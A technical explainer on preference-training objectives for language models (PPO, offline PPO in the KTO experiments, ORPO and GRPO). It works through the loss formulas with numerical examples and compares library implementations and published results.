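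Most implementations compute advantages with generalised advantage estimation (GAE). Working backwards from the last token, with V_t as the predicted reward just before token t,

```
δ_t = reward_t + γ · V_(t+1) − V_t
A_t = δ_t + γ · λ · A_(t+1)
```

The discount factor γ is usually 1 for language models, and this λ is unrelated to loss aversion. Take a three-token response with a final score of 1, no KL penalty, and value-model predictions of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. With λ = 0.95, the advantages are 0.766, 0.490 and 0.200. With λ = 1, they are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, which is the final score minus each prediction. With λ = 0, they are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, so each token gets credit only for the change in prediction that immediately follows it. A lower λ gives less noisy advantages but relies more on the value model being right.

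This procedure needs a lot of memory because the policy, the reference model, the reward model and often a separate value model must all be available during training. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, trained on eight H100 GPUs and still had to move the reference and reward models into CPU memory for their largest policy, with 6.9 billion parameters. Some relatives of PPO, including RLOO and GRPO, do without the value model. RLOO compares each response's reward with the average for other responses to the same prompt. Hugging Face's *Putting RL back in RLHF* (2024) reports that RLOO needed roughly 50 to 70 per cent less GPU memory than PPO and ran two to three times as fast.

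### The clipped loss

In step 6, the trainer compares the current policy with the old one, token by token:

```
q_t   = π_θ(y_t|…) / π_old(y_t|…)
L_PPO = −average of min( q_t · A_t,  clip(q_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_t )
```

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. With the usual ε of 0.2, the range is 0.8 to 1.2. Taking the smaller of the two products means that clipping stops training only in the direction that the advantage favours:

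| Advantage | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | raises the token | raises the token | no gradient |
| Negative | no gradient | lowers the token | lowers the token |

A token with a positive advantage and a ratio of 1.3 contributes no gradient, so its own loss term doesn't bring the ratio back to the clipping limit of 1.2. Updates for other tokens can raise the ratio further, because all tokens share the same parameters.

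In the running example, suppose the reference model is also the old policy, as it is in the first round of a run. If the chosen response's log-ratio of +2 is spread evenly over its 20 tokens, each token's ratio is e^(2/20), about 1.105. If the rejected response's log-ratio of −3 is spread evenly over its 40 tokens, each token's ratio is e^(−3/40), about 0.928. Both ratios are inside the clipping range, so training continues on every token.

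The ratios for whole responses are e² ≈ 7.4 for the chosen response and e^(−3) ≈ 0.05 for the rejected one. If PPO clipped these ratios, and the chosen response had a positive advantage and the rejected one a negative advantage, training on both would stop. Clipping each token's ratio is a much looser limit. A 20-token response could become 38 times as probable with every token at 1.2, and a 40-token response could fall to about 1/7,500 of its old probability with every token at 0.8. The limit also depends on how the change is distributed across tokens. If one token accounted for the chosen response's entire +2, its ratio would be 7.4 and its gradient would be zero, while the other 19 tokens would still have ratios of 1.

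At the first gradient step of each round, the current and old policies are identical, so every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. Clipping matters mainly when the trainer reuses a batch after the policy has changed. Huang and colleagues made four passes over each batch of 512 responses, so their full run of one million responses took about 1,950 rounds and 7,800 gradient steps.

Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* documentation for TRL advises users to check that `val/ratio`, the average ratio, stays near 1. A value of 2 or 0.1 indicates that the updates are too large, but a value near 1 is weak evidence that they are small. If two tokens each had a probability of 0.5 and the policy now gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the ratios are 1.6 and 0.4, and their average under the old policy is still 1. TRL also logs the variance of the ratio and the fraction of updates affected by clipping, which would reveal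 the change.

### "PPO" in the HALOs library

Ethayarajh and colleagues wrote a version of PPO that trains on the same fixed responses as DPO and other offline methods, so that they could compare the methods on equal terms. They acknowledge that calling this version PPO is "somewhat imprecise". The table compares it with TRL's online trainer.

| | Online PPO in TRL | Offline PPO in the KTO experiments |
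|---|---|---|
| Responses | new ones from the policy each round | fixed dataset |
| Reward | reward model's score | +1 if chosen, −1 if rejected |
| Old policy | the policy that generated the batch | the reference model throughout |
| Range for token ratios | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.25 to 4.0 |
| Tokens in the KL estimate | the policy's own | those in the dataset |
| Value estimate | separate model | three-layer head, detached from the policy |

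The rewards of +1 and −1 remove the need for a reward model. Ethayarajh and colleagues call them dummy rewards and chose them for simplicity.

Ethayarajh and colleagues kept the old policy fixed because online PPO was unstable, particularly when training ran across several devices. Earlier work on offline policy gradients had recommended both this change and treating the whole response as a single action, but they did not adopt the second idea because RLHF traditionally assigns advantages to tokens. In the running example, only the token-level approach gives a training signal, because the whole-response ratios of 7.4 and 0.05 lie outside even the wide range of 0.25 to 4.0, while the token ratios are well inside it.

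The range is wide because the old policy is fixed. In online PPO, a token can reach 1.2 times its old probability in one round, and the next round starts from the new level. After eight rounds, its probability could be 4.3 times what it was. With a fixed old policy, the starting point never changes, so the usual range would stop training early. Ethayarajh and colleagues call the interval from 0.25 to 4.0 asymmetric, but it is symmetric on the log scale because it lets a token become four times as probable or a quarter as probable.

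Because the clipping is so loose, the KL penalty matters more. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that adding it made training more stable, as TRL's developers had also found. They estimate it from only the tokens in the responses, not from the two models' full distributions over all possible tokens, because they suspect that probabilities for the other tokens are poorly calibrated. As in KTO, an average over dataset text can be negative, unlike a true KL divergence. Its sign can also depend on how the code takes the mean. In the running example, averaging the log-ratio over all 60 tokens gives −1/60, about −0.017, while averaging within each response first gives (0.1 − 0.075)/2, about +0.013.

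The last change is to the value head, a small network on top of the policy that predicts future reward. In many RLHF libraries it was a single linear layer, and its prediction errors also changed the policy's parameters. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that these updates made the policy worse. They detached the head so its errors no longer affect the policy, and gave it three layers so it could still learn good estimates.

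When the reward is always +1 or −1, arrives at the last token and is not discounted, the value head's correct prediction is +1 for every token of a chosen response and −1 for every token of a rejected one. The head therefore learns to classify responses as chosen or rejected. With λ = 1 and a prediction of 0.6 partway through a chosen response, the next token's advantage is only 0.4. If every prediction were correct, all advantages would be zero and the policy would stop learning from the rewards.

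The clipped loss also distributes its effort differently from DPO and KTO. Inside the range, the gradient for one token is

```
gradient of the loss = −A_t · q_t · gradient of log π_θ(y_t|…)
```

With advantages of +1 and −1, the weights on the example's chosen and rejected tokens are 1.105 and 0.928. As training makes a chosen token more probable, its weight rises until the ratio reaches 4, then drops to zero. In DPO and KTO, the weight fades gradually instead. Rejected tokens that have become more probable are a greater concern, because clipping does not apply to them. At a ratio of 10, such a token would have a weight of 10, so a few of them could dominate a training step.

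Ethayarajh and colleagues report that their version was still unstable and sensitive to its settings, though less so than ordinary RLHF, and they found it difficult to use. Its success with such simple rewards partly led them to design KTO.

### What the HALO proof covers

The proof that clipped PPO is a human-aware loss applies to a single round, with the responses and advantages already computed. It treats them as fixed feedback data and uses the old policy as the reference model. The normalising factor is 1, so the implied reward of a token is the logarithm of its ratio, log q_t. The coefficient is −A_t, and the value function is

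```
v(z) = min( e^z, 1 + ε )     if the advantage is positive
v(z) = max( e^z, 1 − ε )     if the advantage is negative
```

The exponential turns the log-ratio back into the ratio. In the running example, a chosen token has an implied reward of 0.1 and a value of 1.105, while a rejected token has an implied reward of −0.075 and a value of 0.928. Advantages of +1 and −1 give coefficients of −1 and +1. Multiplying the values by these coefficients gives −1.105 and +0.928, which match the clipped loss.

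For this to work, the reference point must be zero. The average log-ratio is zero or more over tokens from the policy, and zero or less over tokens from the old policy, so some mixture of the two averages zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues use that mixture as the reference-point distribution Q. In the first section's two-response prompt, where probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 became 0.8 and 0.2, the mixture is about 54 per cent new policy and 46 per cent old policy. Q therefore depends on both models, which the definition permits. But in the proof they choose this mixture only because it makes the algebra work, and they give no reason to think that people judge text against such a baseline.

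The value function also differs a lot from Kahneman and Tversky's. For a token with a positive advantage, it gets steeper as gains grow, then goes flat at the clipping limit. A gain of 0.1 adds 0.105 and a loss of 0.1 subtracts 0.095, so gains count slightly more than losses, the reverse of loss aversion. For larger changes the limit caps the gain, so a gain of 0.5 adds only 0.2 while a loss of 0.5 subtracts 0.393. The definition of a human-aware loss allows this, and Ethayarajh and colleagues add that v may not be concave because the implied reward is already a logarithm. Liu and colleagues later interpreted clipping itself as corresponding to a bias in how people perceive probability.

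The proof does not cover the complete training procedure. In online PPO the KL penalty is part of the reward, so it affects the loss only through the advantages, which the proof treats as fixed. The frozen reference model therefore does not appear in the formula. The next round has new responses, new advantages and an updated old policy, so its loss is different.

If the trainer adds the KL penalty directly to the loss, the proof's construction fails. For a chosen token with an advantage of 1 and a penalty of 0.05 times the log-ratio, the loss falls as the ratio goes from 1 to 1.2. Past 1.2, the clipped part is constant and the penalty makes the loss rise. The construction multiplies a value function that never decreases by a fixed coefficient, so it cannot produce a loss that both falls and rises.

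The value loss also doesn't fit the HALO formula, because it measures the error in value predictions instead of a log-ratio. This hardly matters when the value head is detached, because the value loss then can't change the policy directly. But if the head sends gradients into parameters it shares with the policy, the trainer minimises a sum of terms, only one of which has been shown to be a HALO.

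### Details that matter online

Huang and colleagues set out to reproduce OpenAI's 2020 experiments on summarising Reddit posts, because other groups had found it hard to replicate its RLHF results. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, with four random seeds for each size and the same learning rate, 3e-6, for SFT, the reward model and PPO. GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones nearly 80 per cent of the time. PPO's summaries were longer than the SFT model's, but they still won more often when the researchers compared summaries of similar length.

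The paper lists more than 20 implementation details, but the evidence for them is uneven. It includes an ablation of reward whitening, while much of the rest is based on OpenAI's code, earlier research or reasoning about the algorithm.

Huang and colleagues turned off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, because it makes the same model give slightly different probabilities each time. If a token's log-probability is −1.0 when the trainer stores it and −1.3 on the next pass, its ratio is 0.74 before any learning has happened, and PPO would clip it because of random noise.

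The reward model cannot validly score a response that hits the length limit before producing an end token, which marks where a response finishes. The model's training loss applies only at that token, so its outputs elsewhere are meaningless. In one sample response, most of the earlier outputs shown were between −7 and −1.8, and the output at the end token was 0.65. Huang and colleagues inferred that OpenAI gave responses without an end token a fixed score of −1, which also discourages the policy from exceeding the length limit. They also advise against using the end token for padding, because SFT would then ignore it and the model would not learn to stop.

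The fixed score of −1 for unfinished responses works only if finished responses usually score higher. To make this more likely, Huang and colleagues normalised the rewards, shifting the reward model's output so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. The shift preserves the ranking of finished responses but changes how they compare with −1. Some finished responses can still score lower. In one of the paper's samples, the 6.9-billion-parameter reward model gave a finished summary −3.4, so the policy would have received a higher reward for leaving it unfinished.

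Hugging Face based TRL's current PPO trainer on this paper, but the trainer handles unfinished responses differently. Its `missing_eos_penalty` option subtracts a number from the reward model's score instead of replacing the score. With a penalty of 1, a score of −4.6 at the cut-off becomes −5.6, whereas the paper's method replaces it with −1. The option is off by default. The default response length is 53 tokens, the length of the longest human summary in the Reddit data, so training a chat model without changing it will cut off most answers.

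Like OpenAI, Huang and colleagues initialized the value model from the reward model instead of from random weights. They cite earlier work in which this gave better gradients early in training and less drift over the run. TRL takes the value model as an argument, so the user has to choose how to initialize it.

Whitening subtracts the batch mean from each number and divides the result by the batch's standard deviation. Huang and colleagues whitened the advantages, which gives them a mean of zero and keeps the size of the policy's steps from depending on the reward model's scale. They also tested an optional form for rewards that adds the mean back. It produced shorter summaries, which GPT-3.5 preferred less often, although summaries of equal length did about as well with or without it. The formula suggests that reward whitening shortens summaries by penalizing each additional token. Most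 tokens have a reward near zero, which becomes slightly negative if the batch has a positive mean and a standard deviation below 1. TRL leaves reward whitening off.

AdamW divides each step by the gradient's recent size plus a small constant, epsilon. Huang and colleagues set epsilon to 1e-5. TRL's documentation lists four general Hugging Face defaults that its PPO trainer changes, and epsilon is not among them, so it stays at 1e-8. For a parameter whose gradient is consistently about 1e-6, the larger epsilon makes the step roughly eleven times smaller. TRL did copy the paper's learning rate, clipping range, β and GAE settings.

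Two of the 1-billion-parameter runs failed even though their total reward was higher than in the other runs. Their KL divergences reached about 50 and 85 nats, which subtracted 2.5 and 4.25 points from the reward at β = 0.05, but the reward model's scores rose by more than that. GPT-3.5 preferred these models' summaries to the human ones less than 20 per cent of the time, and the policy had begun joining words together without spaces. According to TRL's documentation, the total reward should keep rising if training works. These runs met that criterion, so a developer also needs to watch the KL divergence and read samples.

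### What later libraries changed

Newer PPO code estimates value with a model separate from the policy. An older Hugging Face trainer took a policy with a value head attached, while the current one takes a separate value model. In NVIDIA's NeMo RL library, the value model is a language model with a head that outputs one number per token. NVIDIA's *An In-Depth Walkthrough of PPO in NeMo RL* describes this model as the key addition to GRPO, whose data handling and generation code PPO shares.

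To check its current trainer, Hugging Face trained a 1-billion-parameter model starting from the SFT and reward models that Huang and colleagues had released. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the preference rate rose from 33.0 per cent for the SFT model to 64.7 per cent after PPO. The command for this run sets the end token and a penalty of 1 for omitting it, so its settings differ from TRL's defaults.

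Agreement between libraries is weaker evidence of correctness when they share code. According to a note in verl's source code, its developers adapted the function that computes advantages from TRL's PPO trainer, so an error in TRL's version could also be in verl's.

Ordinary clipping doesn't limit the loss on unwanted tokens that have become much more probable, but verl's "dual-clip" option does. It holds the loss constant once a token with a negative advantage has a ratio above 3, so the weight of 10 in the earlier example would become zero. verl's default KL coefficient is 0.001, a fiftieth of TRL's, so the running example's log-ratio of +2 would reduce the reward by 0.002 instead of 0.1. Users can also let the coefficient adapt during training.

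TRL also lets users choose how to estimate the KL penalty for each token:

```
k1 = log[ π_θ / π_ref ]
k3 = π_ref / π_θ − 1 + log[ π_θ / π_ref ]
```

The default estimator is k1, the log-ratio used so far. Hugging Face describes k3 as less noisy and quotes the opinion that it "appears to be a strictly better estimator". Both have the right average. In the two-response prompt, k1 is 0.47 for the first response and −0.92 for the second, while k3 is 0.095 and 0.584, and both average 0.19 under the policy.

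PPO, however, subtracts the penalty from the reward and learns from the difference between responses. With k1, the response that the policy now favours has the higher penalty, so training pushes the policy back towards the reference model. k3 instead gives the higher penalty to the response that has become rare, so training makes it rarer. Switching `kl_estimator` from k1 to k3 can weaken or reverse the penalty's restraint on the policy, and this change in incentive does not show in the logged KL divergence.

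## ORPO and the missing reference model

Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) needs only the policy in memory, whereas online PPO can need four models at once. Hong, Lee and Thorne (*ORPO*, 2024) designed ORPO to start directly from a pretrained model and combine SFT and preference training in a single stage.

### The loss

For a preference pair, ORPO adds a preference term to the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen response:

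```
log P(y|x) = average log-probability of the tokens in y
odds(y|x)  = P(y|x) / (1 − P(y|x))

L_SFT  = −log P(y_w|x)
L_OR   = −log σ( log odds(y_w|x) − log odds(y_l|x) )
L_ORPO = average of  L_SFT + λ · L_OR
```

Here λ is simply the weight of the preference term and has nothing to do with loss aversion. Odds compare the probability that something happens with the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 0.5 gives odds of 1 and a probability of 0.8 gives odds of 4. The running example works out as follows:

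| | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability, policy | −0.9 | −1.075 |
| P | 0.407 | 0.341 |
| Odds | 0.685 | 0.518 |
| Log odds | −0.378 | −0.658 |

The log odds differ by 0.279, so L_OR is −log σ(0.279), about 0.563. With λ = 0.1, the total loss is 0.9 + 0.056 = 0.956. Before training, both responses had an average log probability of −1.0, so L_OR was 0.693 and the total was 1.069. L_OR started at 0.693 only because the two averages in this example were equal. ORPO has no fixed starting loss as DPO does, so the first logged value can't be used to check the set-up.

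In Hong and colleagues' odds formula, P is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Their explanation that odds of k mean the model is k times more likely to generate the response than not to is therefore not literally true. The policy's probability of producing the whole chosen response is e^(−18), about 15 in a billion.

The averaging is essential because summed log-probabilities mostly measure which response is longer. With sums of −18 and −43, both probabilities are so small that the odds equal them almost exactly, and the log odds differ by 25. L_OR is then about 0.00000000001, and its gradient is just as small. L_OR would have been practically zero before training too, when the sums were −20 and −40, so the model would never have learned anything about preferences from this pair. If people had preferred the 40-token response instead, L_OR would be 25 and its gradient would have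 nearly full weight.

Not all secondary sources state the formula accurately. *RainbowPO* (2024), which compares preference losses in a common notation, writes out the average explicitly. The survey *LLM Post-Training* (2025) calls π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x) an odds ratio, but it lacks the 1 − P terms, so it is a ratio of probabilities. Implementing the survey's version with averaged log-probabilities would give 0.609 for the example instead of 0.563.

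### Why ORPO needs both terms

In a pilot experiment, Hong and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small language model, on only the chosen responses in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. The rejected responses became more probable along with the chosen ones, and sometimes more probable than them, because cross-entropy has no penalty for rejected responses. When the researchers added L_OR with λ = 1, the rejected responses became less probable, while the chosen ones stayed about as probable as under SFT.

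L_OR would be a poor objective by itself because it depends only on the gap between the two responses. If their average log-probabilities fell to −3 and −3.27, L_OR would still be 0.563, even though the policy would now assign both responses very low probability. The SFT term, however, would rise from 0.9 to 3. Like the reference model in DPO, this term discourages the policy from moving away from the text it was trained on, but it ties the policy to the dataset rather than to an earlier model.

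The gradient of the preference term is

```
w = 1 / ( 1 + odds(y_w|x)/odds(y_l|x) )

gradient of L_OR = −w · [ gradient of log P(y_w|x) / (1 − P(y_w|x))
                          − gradient of log P(y_l|x) / (1 − P(y_l|x)) ]
```

The paper omits the leading minus sign. In the example, w is 0.431, and the coefficients on the two average log-probabilities are 0.726 for the chosen response and 0.654 for the rejected one. Multiplied by λ = 0.1, they become 0.073 and 0.065, while the SFT term has a coefficient of 1. At this setting, ORPO therefore mostly imitates the chosen response and only lightly pushes the model away from the rejected one. The 1 − P in the denominators amplifies the gradient more when P is high, by a factor of 1.1 at P = 0.1 and 10 at P = 0.9, although Hong and colleagues write that it amplifies the gradient when P is low.

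ORPO uses odds rather than plain probabilities because a loss based on the probability ratio has to push the rejected response's probability further down to reach the same value. Suppose the chosen response's average log-probability stays at −0.9 while training reduces the preference term to 0.105. With odds, the rejected response's average log-probability must fall to about −2.6. With the probability ratio, it must fall to −3.1, or to −11.9 if the log ratio is multiplied by a β of 0.2, as in DPO-style losses. In the ORPO paper's ablation on UltraFeedback, the probability ratio quickly drove rejected responses below −4, whereas the odds ratio did so only after the model had begun to overfit. The choice matters less for text to which the model assigns low probability, because its odds and probability are nearly equal.

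The value of λ changes what training does to both responses. Hong and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback with three values:

| λ | Chosen responses | Rejected responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | more probable | no decrease |
| 0.5 | more probable | less probable |
| 1.0 | less probable | less probable, with a wider gap |

At λ = 1.0, the SFT term did not prevent the chosen response from losing probability along with the rejected one, a familiar problem in DPO. On MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 scores, the λ = 1.0 model did worse than the λ = 0.1 model on extraction, mathematics and reasoning, and better on humanities, role-play and STEM questions. The researchers used 0.1 for their main Mistral models, 0.2 for Llama-2 and 0.25 for Phi-2.

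### What leaving out the reference model saves

For each pair, DPO runs two responses through both the policy and the reference model, which makes four forward passes, while ORPO needs only two. Total computation falls by less than half, because both methods also need a backward pass through the policy for each response. If a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, a common rule of thumb, DPO takes the equivalent of about eight forward passes per pair and ORPO about six.

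Dropping the reference model also typically frees two bytes of memory per parameter. Full training with AdamW often takes around 16 bytes per parameter for the policy's weights, gradients and optimiser state, so the reference model adds about an eighth. DPO can get most of the same saving by caching the reference log-probabilities, which the HALOs library supports. LoRA also gives DPO most of this saving, since a trainer can switch off the added matrices and use the frozen base weights as the reference model.

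ORPO still has to process both responses in a pair. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that their KTO variant without a reference model uses less memory than ORPO, because a batch of m examples contains m responses instead of 2m.

Skipping the separate SFT stage is convenient but doesn't guarantee a shorter run. Hong and colleagues gave their DPO baselines one pass of SFT and up to three of DPO. They report 10 passes for ORPO, and for most models they kept the checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss.

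### ORPO is not a HALO under the 2024 definition

The KTO paper's definition of a human-aware loss seems to exclude ORPO, although Contextual AI describes its HALOs repository as implementing "DPO, KTO, PPO, ORPO, and other human-aware loss functions". Under that definition, a human-aware loss applies a value function to the log-ratio between the policy and a reference model, and ORPO's formula has no reference model.

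ORPO also fails the invariance test, which requires the loss to be the same for any model used as both policy and reference. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 1.069 when the example's reference model is used for both and 0.956 when the example's policy is. L_OR alone falls from 0.693 to 0.563, so the SFT term is not the only cause.

Defining ORPO's reference model as a fixed uniform distribution over all text would exempt ORPO from the test, because the policy could then never be swapped in as the reference. But plain SFT would be exempt in the same way, so the definition would exclude much less.

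This classification is an inference from the definition of a HALO. Ethayarajh and colleagues call ORPO "reference-free" and use it as a baseline, but don't say whether it is a HALO. The only non-HALOs they compare with HALOs are SLiC and conditional SFT. Hong and colleagues cite KTO as a method that doesn't need preference pairs, but don't discuss the definition. The repository's description may use "human-aware" loosely, for any loss that learns from human feedback. In any case, evidence that HALOs outperform other losses does not support ORPO.

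### Where implementations differ

ORPO's λ is easy to confuse with DPO's β because Hugging Face's TRL library calls it `beta`. The training library Swift uses the same name, and its documentation page *RLHF* notes that `--beta` sets λ. In DPO, β is inside the sigmoid and a higher value keeps the policy closer to the reference model, whereas in TRL's ORPO, `beta` is outside the sigmoid and a higher value strengthens the preference term.

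The documentation string in EasyDeL's ORPO configuration gives `beta` a third meaning. It puts `beta` inside the sigmoid, multiplying the difference in log odds, and doesn't mention the SFT term. With `beta` at 0.1, the example's preference term would be 0.679 instead of 0.1 × 0.563 = 0.056. The gradients are similar at first but diverge as training widens the difference in log odds. At a difference of 5, the gradient with `beta` inside the sigmoid is more than 50 times as large, so training would keep widening gaps that ORPO as published would barely widen. EasyDeL's module for the loss imports a cross-entropy function, which suggests that the loss does include the SFT term. A documentation string can be out of date, so anyone reusing a value of λ in EasyDeL should read the loss function first.

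TRL's logs are easy to misread too. According to Hugging Face, `rewards/chosen` is the policy's mean log-probability multiplied by `beta`. For the example it would be −0.09, and `rewards/rejected` would be about −0.108. These values can never be positive, so a negative reward for chosen responses is normal, whereas in DPO it means the policy gives them a lower probability than the reference model does. `log_odds_chosen` is the log odds ratio, 0.279 in the example, and the confusingly named `log_odds_ratio` is the log-sigmoid of that value, −0.563.

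TRL's function for computing log-probabilities returns sums unless the caller requests averages. A developer who uses it in a custom ORPO trainer without requesting averages will get the nearly flat loss described above, and the run won't crash.

Implementations can also differ in whether the SFT term covers the prompt. Suppose the example's prompt has 30 tokens with an average log-probability of −2. If the term covers only the chosen response, it is 0.9. If it also covers the prompt, it is (60 + 18)/50 = 1.56, and each response token has a weight of 1/50 instead of 1/20. The preference term doesn't change, so it becomes 2.5 times as strong relative to the SFT signal on the response, and λ = 0.1 behaves more like 0.25. The policy also learns to write prompts. Hugging Face describes TRL's `nll_loss` as the loss "over chosen responses", but this could still include the prompt, because trainers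 usually store the prompt and response as one sequence. Whether it does depends on the labels, since cross-entropy skips any token whose label is −100.

Hugging Face updated the SFT term in TRL's ORPO trainer, a negative log-likelihood loss, before the trainer's first numbered release. It lists both the new trainer and the update in the notes for release 0.8.2, so only people who had installed a development version between the two changes could have trained without the correction.

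The term log(1 − P) is prone to rounding error when P is close to 1, which can happen with short answers that the policy has memorised. If the average log-probability is −0.001, P is 0.999 and log(1 − P) should be about −6.9. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format, 0.999 rounds to 1, so the code takes the logarithm of zero and the log odds become infinite. If this happens to both responses, the difference between their log odds is undefined and can ruin the whole update. Implementations usually prevent this by computing the term in 32-bit precision and using `expm1`, which calculates e^x − 1 accurately when x is near zero. An empty response causes a different failure, because computing its average log-probability means dividing by zero tokens. Hong and colleagues removed pairs with an empty response or two identical responses.

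Hong and colleagues trained ORPO with a maximum learning rate of 8e-6, eight times EasyDeL's default of 1e-6. Their rate is close to the 1e-5 they used for SFT, which makes sense because the ORPO loss is mostly SFT. EasyDeL's default is typical for DPO, and a user who keeps it may get a weak model and attribute the result to the ORPO loss instead of the learning rate.

### The 2024 results and a later test

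Hong and colleagues' main evidence is AlpacaEval win rates, judged by a GPT-4 model. Version 1 compares a model's responses with those of OpenAI's older text-davinci-003, and version 2 compares them with GPT-4's.

| Model | AlpacaEval 1 (%) | AlpacaEval 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 (2.7B), SFT | 48.4 | 0.1 |
| Phi-2, SFT then DPO | 50.6 | 0.8 |
| Phi-2, ORPO | 71.8 | 6.4 |
| Llama-2 Chat 7B | 71.3 | 5.0 |
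| Llama-2 7B, ORPO | 81.3 | 9.4 |
| Zephyr-β 7B | 90.6 | 11.0 |
| Mistral 7B, ORPO | 87.9 | 11.3 |
| Mistral 7B, ORPO on cleaned data | 91.4 | 12.2 |

The Phi-2 comparison is less decisive than it looks because its DPO baseline is suspiciously weak. Hong and colleagues trained that baseline with a learning rate of 5e-6, five times the rate in the DPO paper. With Llama-2, their own SFT and SFT-plus-DPO models produced outputs that nobody could evaluate. They take this as support for ORPO, but a failure at the SFT stage more likely points to a problem with the set-up.

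Zephyr-β is a better comparison, since another team built it from Mistral 7B with SFT and then DPO on UltraFeedback. On AlpacaEval 2, ORPO scores 0.3 points higher than Zephyr-β when trained on the ordinary dataset and 1.2 points higher when trained on a cleaned version, but each score has an uncertainty of about one point. The result is still respectable for a single stage of training.

The results of the controlled runs with OPT models are more mixed. A reward model scored the responses, and ORPO beat SFT and PPO at every model size. Its win rate against DPO on HH-RLHF was 41.7 per cent at 125 million parameters, 49.4 at 350 million and 70.9 at 1.3 billion. On UltraFeedback the figures were 48.8, 50.5 and 57.8. Hong and colleagues conclude that ORPO's advantage grows with model size, although three small models are weak evidence of a trend.

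The KTO paper, also from 2024, is much less favourable. Alongside their KTO ablations, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained DPO and ORPO models from the same starting point, Zephyr-β-SFT:

| | SFT only | DPO | ORPO (λ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 57.2 | 58.2 | 57.1 |
| GSM8K | 39.0 | 40.0 | 36.5 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 30.1 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| BBH | 46.3 | 44.1 | 47.5 |
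| TydiQA | 36.3 | 36.5 | 38.5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 6.4 | 7.8 | 5.0 |

ORPO hardly changed the SFT model. Judging by the scores, the GSM8K test seems to have had 200 questions, so the 2.5-point loss would be five questions. ORPO had the best TydiQA score of any method in the paper. KTO without a reference model scored 36.8 on TydiQA and only tied with ORPO on HumanEval. These results undercut the claim by Ethayarajh and colleagues that this KTO variant "strictly outperforms" ORPO.

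Different settings probably explain part of the gap between the two papers. Ethayarajh and colleagues started from a model that had already gone through SFT, so it had less to learn from ORPO's largest term. Unless they made an unstated exception for ORPO, they also used their default DPO learning rate of 5e-7, a sixteenth of Hong and colleagues' rate. DPO also scored lower in their set-up, at 7.8 on AlpacaEval 2 against 11.0 for Zephyr-β, which suggests that their training or judging lowered the scores of every method. But KTO reached 12.5 under the same general conditions, so the settings did not prevent a large improvement. ORPO's weakness in mathematics may be real, since Hong and colleagues found that their own best model lacked mathematical and coding skills and suspected that UltraFeedback had too few such examples. A fair test would start from the pretrained model and tune the learning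 rate separately for each method.

In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) used ORPO closer to the way its designers intended, training Llama 3 8B for one pass over HH-RLHF without prior SFT. They measured racial bias, not answer quality. Their test gives the model the same message in African American English and in Standard American English, and compares the personality traits it associates with each speaker. ORPO shifted these associations more than some of the other methods did, but the overall pattern remained after training with ORPO, DPO or RLOO.

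## GRPO and the humanline variants

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) keeps PPO's clipped loss but calculates advantages by comparing several responses to the same prompt, so it needs no value model. The 2024 paper *DeepSeekMath* introduced it to train a model for mathematics. Libraries have since changed how they average the loss, scale the advantages and penalise drift from the reference model, so the name now covers several objectives. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh later proposed "humanline" variants of GRPO, DPO and KTO, with two changes meant to give training on fixed datasets the benefits of online training.

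### Advantages from a group

In the version that Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* describes, the policy generates G responses to each prompt, and a reward model or a program scores them. The advantage of response i is

```
A_i = ( R_i − mean of the group's rewards ) / standard deviation of the group's rewards
```

GRPO gives every token in the response this same advantage, whereas PPO can use its value model to give more credit to the token where the answer started to go right.

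If the running example's two responses form a group with rewards of +1 and −1, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so the advantages are also +1 and −1. (Code that divides by n − 1 in the standard deviation would get ±0.71.) If all responses in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the reward adds nothing to the policy's gradient for that prompt. TRL logs the share of such cases as `frac_reward_zero_std`. A high value suggests that the prompts are too easy or too hard.

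Larger groups take more compute to generate and may not be necessary. *It Takes Two: Your GRPO Is Secretly DPO* (2025) reports that two responses per prompt worked as well as sixteen, according to Hugging Face's *Paper Index*. The paper argues that GRPO learns mainly from the contrast between good and bad responses, as DPO does.

By default, TRL updates the policy only once for each batch of generated responses, so every token ratio is 1 and clipping never takes effect. The loss is then the negative average of the advantages, so its value barely reflects progress, although its gradient still trains the policy.

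### Averaging over responses or over tokens

With the reference model as the old policy, the running example's token ratios are 1.105 for the chosen response and 0.928 for the rejected one, as they were for PPO. The original GRPO objective averages within each response and then across responses:

```
( 1.105 − 0.928 ) / 2  =  +0.09
```

DAPO, a 2025 training system, averages over all the tokens in the group instead:

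```
( 20 × 1.105 − 40 × 0.928 ) / 60  =  −0.25
```

Dr. GRPO, from another 2025 paper, adds up the tokens and divides by the number of responses and by a constant length, usually the maximum response length. If that length is 100, the result is −0.075. Training maximises all three quantities, and the negative values are harmless. Before the policy moved, the three objectives were 0, −0.33 and −0.10, so each has risen. The important difference is how strongly each version pushes on a token:

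| Averaging | Objective | Weight on a chosen token | Weight on a rejected token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per response (original GRPO) | +0.089 | 0.0276 | 0.0116 |
| Over all tokens (DAPO) | −0.250 | 0.0184 | 0.0155 |
| Constant length of 100 (Dr. GRPO) | −0.075 | 0.0055 | 0.0046 |

Under the original average, doubling the length of a wrong answer halves the penalty on each of its tokens, so the policy can reduce the per-token penalty by making wrong answers longer. DAPO's average gives every token in a group the same weight, but that weight is still smaller when the other responses in the batch are long. Dr. GRPO's constant removes that effect too.

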